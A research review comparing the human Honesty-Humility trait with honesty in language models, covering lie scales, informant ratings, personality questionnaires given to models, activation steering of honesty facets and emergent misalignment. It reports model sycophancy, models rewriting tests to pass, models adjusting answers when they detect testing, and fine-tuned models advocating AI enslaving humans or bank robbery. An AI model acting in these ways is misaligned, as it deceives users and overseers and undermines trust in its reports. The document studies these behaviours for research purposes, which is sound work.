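The same study measured how much flattering self-description weakens prediction. Scores from real job applications predicted later behaviour only slightly less well than scores from confidential research. Most applicants evidently gave more flattering answers but kept their rank relative to one another.

Comparing traits cannot rule out a narrower kind of positivity. Someone might overrate his own morals but judge his temper, diligence and social skills realistically. His Honesty-Humility score would be too high, and none of his other scores would show it.

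### Impression-management scales

Psychologists have long tried to identify respondents who describe themselves too favorably by using lie scales, also called social-desirability or impression-management scales. The items describe admirable things that hardly anyone always does and bad things that most people sometimes do. Respondents might have to say, for example, whether they have ever kept extra change that a cashier gave them by mistake. Psychologists count a person who denies all such lapses as a probable liar.

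*Impression management in daily life* (Uziel and Schmidt-Barad, 2023) recounts how psychologists later split this idea in two. Paulhus's widely used questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has one scale for impression management, meant to measure deliberately flattering self-description, and another for self-deceptive enhancement, meant to measure an unconscious bias in one's own favour. The two scales correspond closely to the deliberate and sincere versions of the objection.

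Scales meant to detect flattering self-descriptions can't separate a liar who claims to give back extra change from a scrupulous person who really does, because both give the same answer. High scorers should cheat more when given the chance if the scale mostly picks up liars, and less if it mostly picks up scrupulous people.

Ratings from people who know someone well can help show whether that person's self-description is accurate or only flattering. De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig (2014), in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, studied 1,106 students and their friends, relatives or partners. Students' own impression-management scores correlated .45 with the scores these people gave them. If the students had been lying, the people around them would have had no reason to give matching answers. Honesty-Humility was by far the best predictor of impression management, both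 in the students' self-ratings and in the ratings by others. The impression-management scale, which is meant to detect flattering self-descriptions, therefore seems to measure much the same thing as Honesty-Humility.

Uziel (2014), in *Impression management ("Lie") scales are associated with interpersonally oriented self-control, not other-deception*, had 99 people, who were not anonymous, describe both themselves and their ideal selves. Someone whose two descriptions nearly match is claiming to be close to perfect. By this measure, people with high impression-management scores were relatively humble, while those with high self-deception scores tended to self-enhance. In 70 pairs of acquaintances, Uziel found strong agreement between self-reports and other people's reports only for impression management. De Vries and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found some agreement for self-deception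 too (.34), so self-deception scores probably also partly reflect what people are actually like.

Researchers have also checked whether people with high impression-management scores describe the rest of their personality less accurately. If they were distorting their answers, their self-descriptions should match their friends' descriptions of them less closely than other people's self-descriptions do. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad cite several studies that found no such difference, the most recent by Müller and Moshagen.

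Evidence from actual cheating is more mixed. In *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015), Zettler, Hilbig, Moshagen and others gave an impression-management scale to people who had no particular reason to flatter themselves, then gave them an anonymous task in which they could cheat for money. They reported that people with low scores cheated more, the reverse of what a lie scale should show. But when Hilbig and colleagues later tested 1,916 people on two occasions, neither impression-management scales nor other lie scales predicted dishonesty in either direction.

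The two results conflict on whether these scales measure a kind of honesty that affects cheating. High scorers did not cheat more in either case, so neither result supports using the scales as lie detectors.

The later result is still somewhat surprising. If impression management correlates .50 with Honesty-Humility and is related to cheating only through this overlap, its odds ratio should be roughly the square root of 0.53, or 0.73. Nearly 4,000 responses should usually be enough to detect an effect of that size. Either the overlap was smaller, or the part of Honesty-Humility that overlaps with impression management is not the part that predicts cheating. The later study deserves more weight because it was large and preregistered, and the researchers had predicted the null result.

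One possible explanation comes from Uziel and Schmidt-Barad's own theory that impression-management scales measure self-control around other people. They asked 154 students, three times a day for ten days, whether they were alone and how much self-control they were exerting. Students with high impression-management scores reported more self-control around others than alone. Such people might behave well in front of others but no better than anyone else when they roll a die in private. This is only a possibility, because the study relied on self-reports and did not measure cheating.

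Researchers often "control for" desirability by adding an impression-management scale to a regression. Because it is uncertain what these scales measure, the result can mislead. The earlier formula for two predictors shows how. Suppose Honesty-Humility correlates −.30 with cheating and .60 with the impression-management scale. If that scale measures honesty just as well as the questionnaire does, it also correlates −.30 with cheating, and the weight for Honesty-Humility shrinks to −.19. A careless reader would conclude that more than a third of the effect was flattery, although no one in the example flattered themselves. If the scale is unrelated to cheating, as in the later study, the weight instead grows to −.47, and the same reader would conclude that flattery had been hiding part of the effect.

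It is therefore better not to use these scales to correct self-reports. Anglim and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from earlier research, in which corrections removed at least as much real variation in personality as bias and sometimes made self-reports agree less with other people's reports. Better measures of self-flattery don't necessarily help. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) measured self-enhancement by comparing people's judgments of themselves with their judgments of others and with others' judgments of them. This measure predicted people's ratings of their own intelligence just as well as their actual intelligence did, but controlling for it did not make the self-ratings more accurate.

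### Reports from friends and relatives

In informant reports, someone else describes the person, which avoids relying on the person's self-image. If Honesty-Humility were only a flattering self-description, friends' descriptions of people should not match how those people describe themselves.

In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, pairs of people who knew each other well agreed moderately closely about each other's Honesty-Humility. Agreement was still moderately high after the researchers removed the effects of real and assumed similarity. They did this because honest people tend to assume that their friends are honest, and if they also choose honest friends, two people could describe each other correctly without having noticed anything. The remaining agreement suggests that close acquaintances do notice how honest someone is.

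Informants are also biased. Participants usually choose their own informants, and they choose people who like them. A charming man and his friends may all think well of him because of his charm, so they would rate him as honest whether he is or not. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis with 33,033 participants, found that people rate their own Big Five traits no more favourably on average than informants do. It presents this as evidence against general self-enhancement, but the same result would occur if friends were just as generous as the people they were describing.

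Knowing someone intimately doesn't seem to solve the problem. Another meta-analysis, *An other perspective on personality*, found that intimacy makes informants considerably more accurate about traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, but hardly more accurate about traits on which people judge others strongly, such as Agreeableness. This may be because close friends are less willing to think badly of a person. People judge others at least as strongly on Honesty-Humility as on Agreeableness.

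Self-ratings may agree with a friend's ratings only because both people like the person being rated, so one test is whether agreement remains after removing the effect of liking. Helzer and co-authors had students and members of the public rate themselves on six moral traits, and had friends, relatives or acquaintances rate them too. The two sets of ratings agreed on a general factor of good character, which liking could explain. They also agreed on what remained of the individual traits after the researchers separated out this factor. Liking does not easily explain why a friend would agree with someone about which of that person's virtues are stronger.

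Pringle, Sun and Carlson related self-ratings and informant ratings of moral character to behaviour. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, describes their two studies, with 266 students and 192 other participants. They divided impressions of a person's moral character into what the person and the informants agreed on, what only the person believed, and what only the informants believed. They also controlled for the tendency to see oneself or others positively. The agreed part made up less than a fifth of the overall impression, and people's private views of themselves made up about a quarter. In the second study, participants who scored higher on the agreed part were more generous in a public goods game.

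This is some of the best evidence that moral reputation reflects more than charm, because charm alone should have little effect on ratings with positivity removed. It is weaker evidence about Honesty-Humility in particular, because the ratings covered kindness and loyalty as well as honesty and fairness, and any of these could make someone more generous with a group.

Friends' descriptions also predicted behaviour in a study of 276 people by McAuliffe and others (2018). Participants who were generous in a dictator game tended to cooperate in a trust game, and this general cooperativeness was moderately related to how altruistic and trustworthy both their peers and they themselves said they were. Participants' flattering views of themselves can't produce the correlation with their peers' ratings.

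Both studies are about sharing money, which friends have many chances to observe. Friends are less likely to know whether someone would lie about a die roll, because a successful lie leaves nothing for them to see. An informant's rating could therefore fail to predict secret cheating even if the trait were real.

### Holding a general factor constant

The most direct approach is to estimate general positivity from the questionnaire itself and separate it from the traits. Researchers disagree about whether the HEXACO questionnaire contains a general positivity factor. De Vries looked for one in two samples and reported, in *No evidence for a General Factor of Personality* (2011), that some analyses showed no general factor, while others produced one that was unrelated to the general factors of Big Five questionnaires. That would be unexpected if these factors all measured the same tendency.

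Anglim and colleagues did find a general factor, using a bifactor model. In this model, each answer depends on two things at once, the trait that the item is meant to measure and a general evaluative factor that affects all items:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j T_i + \gamma_j G_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to item $j$, $T_i$ is their level of the trait, $G_i$ is their score on the general factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The loadings $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ show how strongly the item reflects the trait and the general factor, respectively. Because $\gamma_j$ can differ between items on the same scale, it can distinguish a loaded question about honesty from a fairly neutral one.

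The general factor was clearly related to looking good. Job applicants, and students told to fake a job application, changed their answers most on the items that loaded strongly on it. Applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher on the factor than non-applicants, and including it in the model removed about two-thirds of the difference between the groups on the other traits.

The table shows how Honesty-Humility correlated with the other five traits among non-applicants, before and after Anglim and colleagues added the general factor.

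| Trait | Without the general factor | With the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| HEXACO Agreeableness | .50 | .17 |
| Conscientiousness | .51 | −.05 |
| Extraversion | .34 | −.34 |
| Openness to Experience | .27 | .08 |
| Emotionality | −.17 | .29 |

Much of the overlap between Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness in these data therefore comes from something that all the desirable traits share. With that shared part removed, honesty still forms a distinct factor, only weakly related to patience and forgiveness. A model of this kind always moves some of the overlap between traits into the general factor, so the exact figures in the last column matter less than the fact that the honesty items still group together.

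The same data give a rough estimate of Honesty-Humility's loading on a general factor. When a single factor is fitted to the correlations between non-applicants' six scale scores, Honesty-Humility has a loading of about .41, compared with .63 for Extraversion and .56 for HEXACO Agreeableness. If that factor is general positivity, it accounts for about 17% of the variance in Honesty-Humility scores. Correcting all the correlations for measurement error, as in the middle column of the table, raises the loading to about .58 and the share to a third. Both estimates are probably too high for the general population, because the scales overlapped more in this sample than they do in a representative one.

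Honesty-Humility's low loading on the general factor, compared with Extraversion's, fits other findings. In *Phenotypic and genetic relations between the HEXACO dimensions and trait emotional intelligence*, emotional self-confidence, which some researchers identify with the general factor, correlated most strongly with Extraversion and least with Honesty-Humility. De Vries reanalyzed data on popularity and argued that one supposed general factor was just Extraversion. Van der Linden disputed this in *The General Factor of Personality and peer-rated social status* (2011). Either way, a factor that consists largely of confidence and sociability is unlikely to explain who cheats, since extraverts cheat no less than introverts.

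Nobody appears to have published the decisive test, which would check whether Honesty-Humility predicts cheating or choices in economic games when the questionnaire's general factor is held constant. Pringle and her co-authors controlled for positivity, but they related generosity to moral character as a whole, which includes kindness and loyalty. Biderman, McAbee and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of evaluative factors from Big Five and HEXACO questionnaires*, separated an evaluative factor from the HEXACO traits, but used it to predict students' grades. The factor did predict grades, which came from university records, so it must reflect something more than flattering answers. Removing it also made the traits' own relationships with grades more negative, so separating the factor can change what a trait seems to predict.

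Published results allow a rough substitute for the missing test. If Honesty-Humility predicted cheating only because of general positivity, each trait would predict cheating in proportion to its loading on the general factor. Given the loadings above and an odds ratio of 0.53 for Honesty-Humility, the odds ratio should be about 0.38 for Extraversion and about 0.42 for HEXACO Agreeableness. The observed odds ratios are 1.10 and 0.91.

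The other five traits should also take over much of the prediction when they are in the same model, because together they measure the general factor far better than Honesty-Humility alone does. If $l_H$ is the loading of Honesty-Humility and the sum covers all six traits, the share of its effect that Honesty-Humility should keep is

$$\frac{1/(1-l_H^2)}{1+\sum_j l_j^2/(1-l_j^2)} \approx .42$$

Its odds ratio should therefore weaken from 0.53 to about 0.76. In Heck and colleagues' data, it stayed at 0.53.

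This calculation applies loadings from one group of people to another, most of whom answered a shorter questionnaire. If the traits overlapped less in the cheating studies, the other five would measure the general factor less well, and Honesty-Humility should have kept more of its effect. But Honesty-Humility would then also contain less general positivity, and Extraversion should still have predicted honest behaviour.

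The calculation does not apply to people who flatter themselves only about their morals, because their other scores would not show it. But for such flattery to explain the results, people with an inflated view of their own honesty would also have to behave more honestly when nobody can check, in which case their scores would hardly be only flattery.

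## Personality questionnaires and simulated people in language models

Honesty-Humility is a dimension along which people differ. To test whether honesty is also separate from warmth in AI, researchers first have to decide what to use in place of people, because factor analysis needs many individuals who differ from one another. One model filling in one questionnaire gives a single set of scores, which cannot show whether any two traits are correlated.

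### Where an honesty factor could appear

Researchers could compare the characters that one model plays. A language model can write as a nurse or a swindler when prompted, so a single model can supply hundreds of respondents. Researchers could also compare different models, much as psychologists compare people, or compare versions of one model before and after further training.

Comparing different models can give a different answer from comparing the characters that one model plays. Suppose a company releases a new model every year, and each one flatters less, cheats less and stays more patient than the last. These virtues would rise together across the models, and factor analysis would find a general goodness factor. A user could still ask the newest model to play a charming fraudster, and it might do so convincingly. Charm and honesty would then be separate across that model's characters.

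A factor found across the characters a model simulates mainly reflects what the model has learned about people. A factor found across models reflects any differences between companies' products, including those caused by how much effort each company puts into training. Neither factor shows whether making a model warmer would also change how honest it is. Testing that requires a training experiment.

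Models may also differ too little from one another. Liu and colleagues point out that developers train models to serve users and be friendly, which removes much of the variation that human questionnaires were designed to detect. For example, if every model refuses to steal, willingness to steal cannot correlate with any other trait.

### What the four facets would mean for a model

Low sincerity has a fairly clear counterpart in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model praises a user's poor business plan much as the shop manager praises her director's poor ideas, but without the manager's motive of winning a promotion. The model's praise may be closer to a white lie told to spare someone's feelings, which in people reflects Agreeableness at least as much as Honesty-Humility. Sycophancy alone is therefore a poor test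 of whether the two traits are separate in models.

In language models, low Fairness corresponds to cheating on tasks. A model told to repair a program until it passes its tests might change the tests instead. Like misreporting a die roll, this obtains an unearned result, and observers can identify it without knowing the model's motives. The questionnaire's own examples, such as bribes and counterfeit money, apply less well to models.

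The other two facets are harder to apply to language models. Modesty might correspond to not overstating one's abilities, but the human facet is mostly about whether a person feels entitled to special treatment. Greed Avoidance has hardly any counterpart, since a model has no use for luxury goods. Researchers could measure whether a model acquires more computing power or access than its task requires, but they would have to show that this behavior belongs with the other facets.

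The mapping also leaves out whether a model admits when it does not know something. This matters a great deal in AI because a model can state a false answer with complete confidence. Many people would call a model honest only if it admitted when it did not know, but no Honesty-Humility item covers this. A person who is sincerely mistaken is not exploiting anyone, so a model could do well on all four facets and still be an unreliable source of information.

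### 310 simulated people

In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) repeated Ashton, Lee and Goldberg's 2004 study of English personality adjectives, but replaced the human participants with 310 characters played by OpenAI's GPT-4.

GPT-4 first wrote a short biography for each character, with a name, age, occupation, hobbies, and two good facts and one bad fact about their personality. The occupations roughly followed the census for England and Wales. GPT-4 then answered as the character, rating on a nine-point scale how accurately each of 1,710 adjectives described them and explaining each rating. Each adjective had a separate prompt.

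The table shows the six factors that Mercer and colleagues extracted. Cronbach's alpha indicates how consistently a set of items measures one thing, and values above about .70 are usually considered acceptable. The last column gives the number of each factor's 30 leading adjectives that describe its opposite end.

| Factor | Leading adjectives | Alpha | Opposite adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | sly, deceptive, manipulative | .94 | 5 |
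| Introversion | ungregarious, distant, untalkative | .97 | 2 |
| Disagreeableness | sharp-tongued, faultfinding, overharsh | .91 | 5 |
| Unconventionality | unconventional, hit-or-miss, distractible | −.20 | 13 |
| Dominance | unbold, mild, soft-spoken | −.47 | 17 |
| Provincial | unliterary, unstudious, unscholarly | −.42 | 15 |

Dishonesty and Disagreeableness were separate, reliable factors. Disagreeableness resembles HEXACO Agreeableness in reverse, with words such as "unforgiving" and "testy" at one end and "tolerant" and "good-tempered" at the other. "Warmthless", a word for coldness, loaded on Introversion instead. The Dishonesty factor is narrower than Honesty-Humility, because none of its leading adjectives is about boasting or luxury.

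The method that Mercer and colleagues used allows separate factors to correlate. Their account of the six factors does not report the correlation between Dishonesty and Disagreeableness, so it is unclear how often the sly characters were also bad-tempered.

They regard the other three factors as incoherent because of their negative alphas. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. For $k$ adjectives, alpha is

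$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the ratings on one adjective and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the characters' summed ratings. If half of the adjectives describe the opposite end and nobody reverses their scores, high and low ratings cancel out in the sum, and alpha becomes negative. With 30 adjectives that correlate at .30 apart from their sign, half of them opposites, alpha is −.44 without reversal and .93 with it. The three factors with negative alphas are exactly those with many opposites, so they may be much more coherent than the figures suggest. This doesn't affect the finding about honesty, but it does weaken the conclusion that GPT-4's characters reproduce only half of a sensible personality structure.

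### Why the characters do not reveal the model's own honesty

One of the characters was Maggie Dupont, a 34-year-old pet carer whose biography says she is extremely patient, kind and empathetic, but manipulates people into doing what she wants. GPT-4 only had to read this to rate her high on "manipulative" and low on "unforgiving". If other characters are honest but short-tempered, dishonesty and ill temper will form separate factors.

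The template for the biographies made this result more likely. Each character had two virtues and one flaw, so a character whose flaw was manipulativeness would seldom also have a bad temper. General goodness could not dominate because no character was good or bad throughout. Real people aren't limited to one flaw, and some are both dishonest and unkind.

An earlier set of characters produced no honesty factor. GPT-4 had mostly written mild flaws, such as "bad time management", into their biographies. All the characters gave identical ratings on 44 adjectives, including "deceitful", "dishonest" and "untrustworthy", so those adjectives could not correlate with anything. Mercer and colleagues think the harsher flaws in the second set are the most likely reason it produced a strong Dishonesty factor.

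They also gave the characters the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The characters' scores on the Dishonesty factor correlated −.81 with their Honesty-Humility scores, so GPT-4 described them consistently. Other models also read the biographies and filled in the questionnaire. The correlation with GPT-4's adjective ratings was −.77 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and −.85 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but only −.21 for a small Llama model. Phi-4 is a weaker check because it learned partly from GPT-4. But Claude comes from a different company, so its close match suggests that the ratings did not measure GPT-4's own honesty.

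A novelist who creates both charming swindlers and rude but honest people understands that charm and honesty don't always go together, but her novels are little evidence of whether she would return a lost wallet. Similarly, the separate factors show that GPT-4 has learned from human writing how people's traits go together, but they don't show how honesty and warmth are related in its own behaviour.

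### Flattering and insulting characters

The separation also appears when a model writes freely in character. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, told three models to behave like people with a high or low score on one HEXACO trait. The models then continued about 3,000 ordinary text openings and about 1,200 chosen because they tend to provoke offensive text. Automatic tools rated how positive, negative or toxic the continuations were. The table gives the averages for the three models.

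| Character | Positive continuations (ordinary openings) | Negative continuations (ordinary openings) | Toxicity score out of 100 (provocative openings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personality assigned | 30% | 4% | 20 |
| High Honesty-Humility | 45% | 4% | 12 |
| Low Honesty-Humility | 91% | 1% | 14 |
| High Agreeableness | 52% | 2% | 9 |
| Low Agreeableness | 23% | 29% | 34 |

Characters low in Agreeableness became hostile. Those low in Honesty-Humility flattered everyone, so their text was by far the most positive, and it was less toxic than text from the models with no assigned personality. When completing an opening about what the speaker thinks of anyone who criticises them, the character low in Agreeableness called such a person an "absolute fool", while the one low in Honesty-Humility said "absolute genius".

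The prompts came from descriptions of high and low scorers, and psychologists include flattery in their description of low Honesty-Humility, so the models were largely following instructions. The experiment is more useful as a warning about measurement, because if a company judged its models by how pleasant and inoffensive their text was, it would rate the dishonest character highly.

Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness had less distinct effects on a test of social bias. The questions did not give enough information to answer, and the biased answer was that, for example, the disabled person was at fault. In two of the three models, low scores on either trait led to more biased answers, though low Agreeableness had the larger effect.

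A language model assigned a personality also may not behave like a person who has it. Mercer and colleagues describe a study by Muhua Huang and others in which simulated people with assigned traits took risks much as real people with those traits do, but did not follow the human pattern in ethical dilemmas. This suggests that simulated people may be a poor way to study honesty.

### Questionnaires given to the models themselves

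Many researchers have given personality questionnaires to language models without asking the models to play a character. The results vary with the wording of the questions and the order of the answer options. More fundamentally, the items may not measure the same traits in a model as they do in people.

According to Liu and colleagues, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) found that human scales such as the HEXACO often failed to reproduce their usual factors in language models. The confirmatory factor analysis did not converge, meaning that the procedure never reached a stable set of loadings. Averaging a model's answers to the ten honesty items still gives a number, but without evidence that the items measure the same thing in the model, that number may not represent any trait.

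Rewriting the items for language models does not seem to be enough. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of two Big Five questionnaires adapted for language models (Zierahn and others, 2026). The new items described well what a model might do, but the answers still did not form five factors.

Human observers have similar trouble. Dregger and colleagues had people use chatbots and rate their personalities, much as friends rate each other in informant reports. In one of three experiments, a standard Big Five questionnaire had poor reliability and produced factors the researchers could not interpret. Across the experiments, agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over to chatbots, but extraversion did not appear as a separate dimension.

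Another approach builds the dimensions from models' answers instead of starting from human traits. Dregger and colleagues' review includes a 2026 study by Contreras that did this and found five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. None is called honesty, but deference sounds related to sycophancy and guardedness might include withholding information, so honesty could be spread over several factors. Dregger and colleagues also note that new labels may hide familiar traits.

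Even a reliable questionnaire score would be of little use if it did not predict what a model does. Han and colleagues tested whether it does in 2025, and Liu and colleagues summarise the finding as a split between words and actions. Training made models describe themselves more consistently, but their behaviour did not become correspondingly consistent. Prompts that assigned a personality changed the self-descriptions but not the matching behaviour. Han and colleagues also suggested that models may have memorised well-known questionnaires from their training data.

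Self-reports often predict human behaviour poorly too. Liu and colleagues cite correlations of roughly 0 to .20 between questionnaires and behavioural tests of self-control, emotional intelligence and risk preference. Psychologists take Honesty-Humility seriously because people's scores predict who lies for money when nobody can check. A model's score would need similar evidence that it predicts the model's behaviour.

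### Do models flatter themselves?

A model that describes itself favourably on every question would appear honest, patient and hard-working at once, as job applicants do. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues reported that language models show a human-like desirability bias on Big Five questionnaires. Companies have since replaced those models several times, and newer evidence is more complicated.

Mercer and colleagues' characters often accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", taking the first to mean open to new ideas and the second to mean steadfast. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 research in which leading models could often recognise that someone was testing them. A model that adjusts its answers when it detects a test could appear more honest on a questionnaire than in use.

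Models sometimes describe themselves less favourably than they behave. Among the 20 behaviours that Liu and colleagues studied, acting rashly when upset showed the largest gap between self-description and behaviour, averaging 47.5 points on a 100-point scale. Models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete situations, the opposite of what simple self-flattery would produce. The answer scale may partly explain this. The questionnaire for this behaviour uses 1 for strong agreement and 4 for strong disagreement, the reverse of the usual order, and nearly all its items describe impulsive behaviour. A model that answered 1 to mean disagreement would therefore appear very impulsive.

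### Tests with concrete situations

Because of these problems, some researchers ask models to choose between actions. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios from police work, each with six reasonable responses, one per HEXACO trait. Models answered as simulated police officers. Their choices were stable across repeated tests, and trait scores estimated from those choices correlated with results on other tests, including a test of truthfulness. Yost and colleagues conclude that scenarios are more reliable than self-reports.

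Their format is less suitable for testing whether honesty and agreeableness are separate traits. A simulated officer who picks the honest response cannot also pick the agreeable one, so a higher count for one trait leaves fewer choices for the others. If the counts for the six traits vary equally and always add up to the number of scenarios, their average correlation must be −.20, whatever traits the model has.

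Liu and colleagues avoided this by testing one behaviour at a time. They used 3,200 scenarios covering 20 behaviours, including the four facets of Honesty-Humility. Each scenario offers two options, one more controlled, cautious or honest than the other. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They tried to make both options equally sensible, each with an attractive reason, so that a model could not just choose the one that sounded more virtuous.

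It is easy to believe that an untidy option can seem as respectable as a tidy one, because some people do cook happily in a messy kitchen. This is much harder to believe for Fairness, where the dishonest option might be to keep someone else's money or take credit for their work when nobody is likely to notice. No reason makes either as respectable as the honest option. The desire to give a good answer therefore probably still affects the honesty scenarios more than the others.

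Across all models and all 20 behaviours, not just honesty, the scenario results differed from the models' questionnaire scores by 22.7 points on average, and a fifth of the differences were 40 points or more. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Suppose a model answers every honesty item in the honest direction but never "strongly", so that it agrees that it would refuse a bribe and disagrees that counterfeit money would tempt it. It scores 75 out of 100 on the questionnaire. If it then chooses the honest option in every scenario, it scores 100 for behaviour, so the two scores differ by 25 points even though the model did what it said it would.

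### Deciding, advising and doing

In the four types of scenario, a model had to decide what it would do itself, advise a user about everyday life, recommend how to handle a task, or carry out the task. For instance, it might decide whether it would praise a weak report to win a favour, advise an employee who is considering this, or write the flattering email.

When Liu and colleagues randomly split the scenarios within each form, a model's results across the 20 behaviours correlated .93 between the halves. Between different forms, the average correlation fell to .76. The two kinds of advice were the most alike, at .89, while personal decisions and carrying out tasks correlated only .63. A model that declines to flatter when asked what it would do may therefore still write a flattering email when given that task.

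For a typical behaviour, a model's highest and lowest results among the four forms were 23.4 points apart. Some of that gap is chance, because each result rests on only 40 scenarios. If a model's true rate were 20% in all four forms, the highest and lowest results would still differ by about 13 points on average. The lower correlations show that the form does affect the results, but the effect is smaller than the 23.4-point gap.

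The high correlations describe the pattern of behaviours within one model. They don't show whether more honest models are also more agreeable, which would require testing many more models than the few Liu and colleagues used. Their 20 behaviours also don't include patience or forgiveness. The scale closest to Agreeableness measures going along with others to win approval, which is not really a virtue.

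### Steering the honesty facets

Liu and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by altering their activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. An activation direction is a pattern in these numbers that researchers can add or remove to change a behaviour.

To find a direction for Sincerity, they took pairs of texts about the same situation, one giving a motive for flattering someone and the other a motive for being genuine. They recorded the activations for both texts, subtracted one from the other, averaged the differences over many pairs and scaled the result to a length of one. They then added it to the activations while the model answered new scenarios:

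$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction, and $c$ sets how far to shift $h$ along $v$. A positive $c$ shifts $h$ towards flattery and a negative $c$ towards sincerity.

Without steering, seven models chose the less controlled or less honest option 21.3% of the time. Steering toward that option raised the rate to 82.7%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 9.6%. These are averages over 20 behaviours, only four of which are honesty facets, so they are a rough guide to how well steering works for honesty. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

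The similarity between the directions is more direct evidence about whether honesty is one trait in a model. Researchers measure it by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the cosine between Fairness and Greed Avoidance was only .02. The cosine between Sincerity and approval-seeking was .54, higher than between any two honesty facets.

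In people, the four facets of Honesty-Humility go together well enough to form a trait. In this language model, flattering someone for an advantage has more in common with trying to be liked than with taking unfair advantage. That fits the suspicion that sycophancy in models is only partly a matter of Honesty-Humility. However, this result may come from the texts used to build the directions, because the descriptions behind both Sincerity and approval-seeking mention winning approval and would produce overlapping directions whatever the model was like. Cosines between directions in one model also don't show how traits correlate across models. The directions for cheating and greed can be unrelated inside one model even if models that cheat more also tend to be greedier.

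Steering a model towards one behaviour can change another even when the cosine between their directions is low. Liu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the direction for a different behaviour, chosen because it was almost unrelated to the one they were testing. The model's choices still shifted by 42.8 percentage points, compared with 77.9 for the matching direction and 9.1 for a random one. One possible reason is a general tendency towards the less controlled option, which would resemble a general goodness factor in reverse. Liu and colleagues favour another explanation, that different motives can lead to the same choice. For example, when steered towards thrill-seeking, the model left its recipes unsorted because hunting for them was exciting. The less controlled option was always labelled A, so anything that made the model favour that letter would also add to the effect.

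Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the reasons a model gives can help. For Sincerity, Liu and colleagues compared two directions, one built from motives for flattery and the other from flattering answers. In a scenario about a professor's paper and a letter of recommendation, the first direction produced calculated praise that ended with "I've got them right where I want them". The second made the model say it would give honest feedback and then gush "You're a genius", which had the warmth of flattery but not its purpose. This is a single example from a small model, but it suggests that developers who try to remove sycophancy using examples of flattering answers might make the model colder without making it more honest.

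## Training experiments on honesty, warmth and helpfulness in AI models

Researchers who train one quality of a model and measure the others mostly use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of example conversations.

### What each view predicts

If a single goodness factor underlies a model's behaviour, training either honesty or warmth should raise or lower both together. If they are separate traits, training one should have little effect on the other. The two might also conflict, with honesty falling as warmth rises, because a model cannot both correct a user's mistake and agree with it.

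Fine-tuning on any data can also damage a model's performance, because it overwrites part of what the model learned earlier. A fair test of warmth training therefore compares the warm model with a second copy trained on the same conversations without the added warmth. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% in the warm copy and to 72% in the neutral one, warmth accounts for only two of the ten percentage points lost.

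A wrong answer is not necessarily dishonest. The MASK benchmark separates error from dishonesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question, used to find out what it believes, with its answer under pressure. For example, a model may know that a product contains harmful substances but tell customers it is healthy when playing a salesperson. MASK counts this as dishonest because the model contradicts its own belief.

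### Emergent misalignment

The main evidence for a common factor is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and others discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model claimed that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that about 20% of answers were of this kind, compared with none before the training.

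Training data other than insecure code can also make a model malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 questions that might draw out malicious or unethical answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models fine-tuned on correct answers to the same training questions did not become malicious.

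A model had been told to write the wrong answers, so the copies trained on them might have picked up traces of a bad character from the wording. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers made it broadly malicious too. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

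The damage is also easy to reverse. The model trained on insecure code gave almost no malicious answers after further training on about 120 examples of secure code, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. A common factor would explain why good examples from an unrelated subject help.

### A shared persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's activations into features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training and tested each by steering.

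The feature that most strongly controls misalignment responds to text by or about morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the badly trained models made them behave better. The increase in the feature's activity was enough to distinguish every misaligned model in the comparison from every well-behaved one.

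Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give bad advice, and their other vices come with them. The process resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid \text{character}) \times P(\text{character})$$

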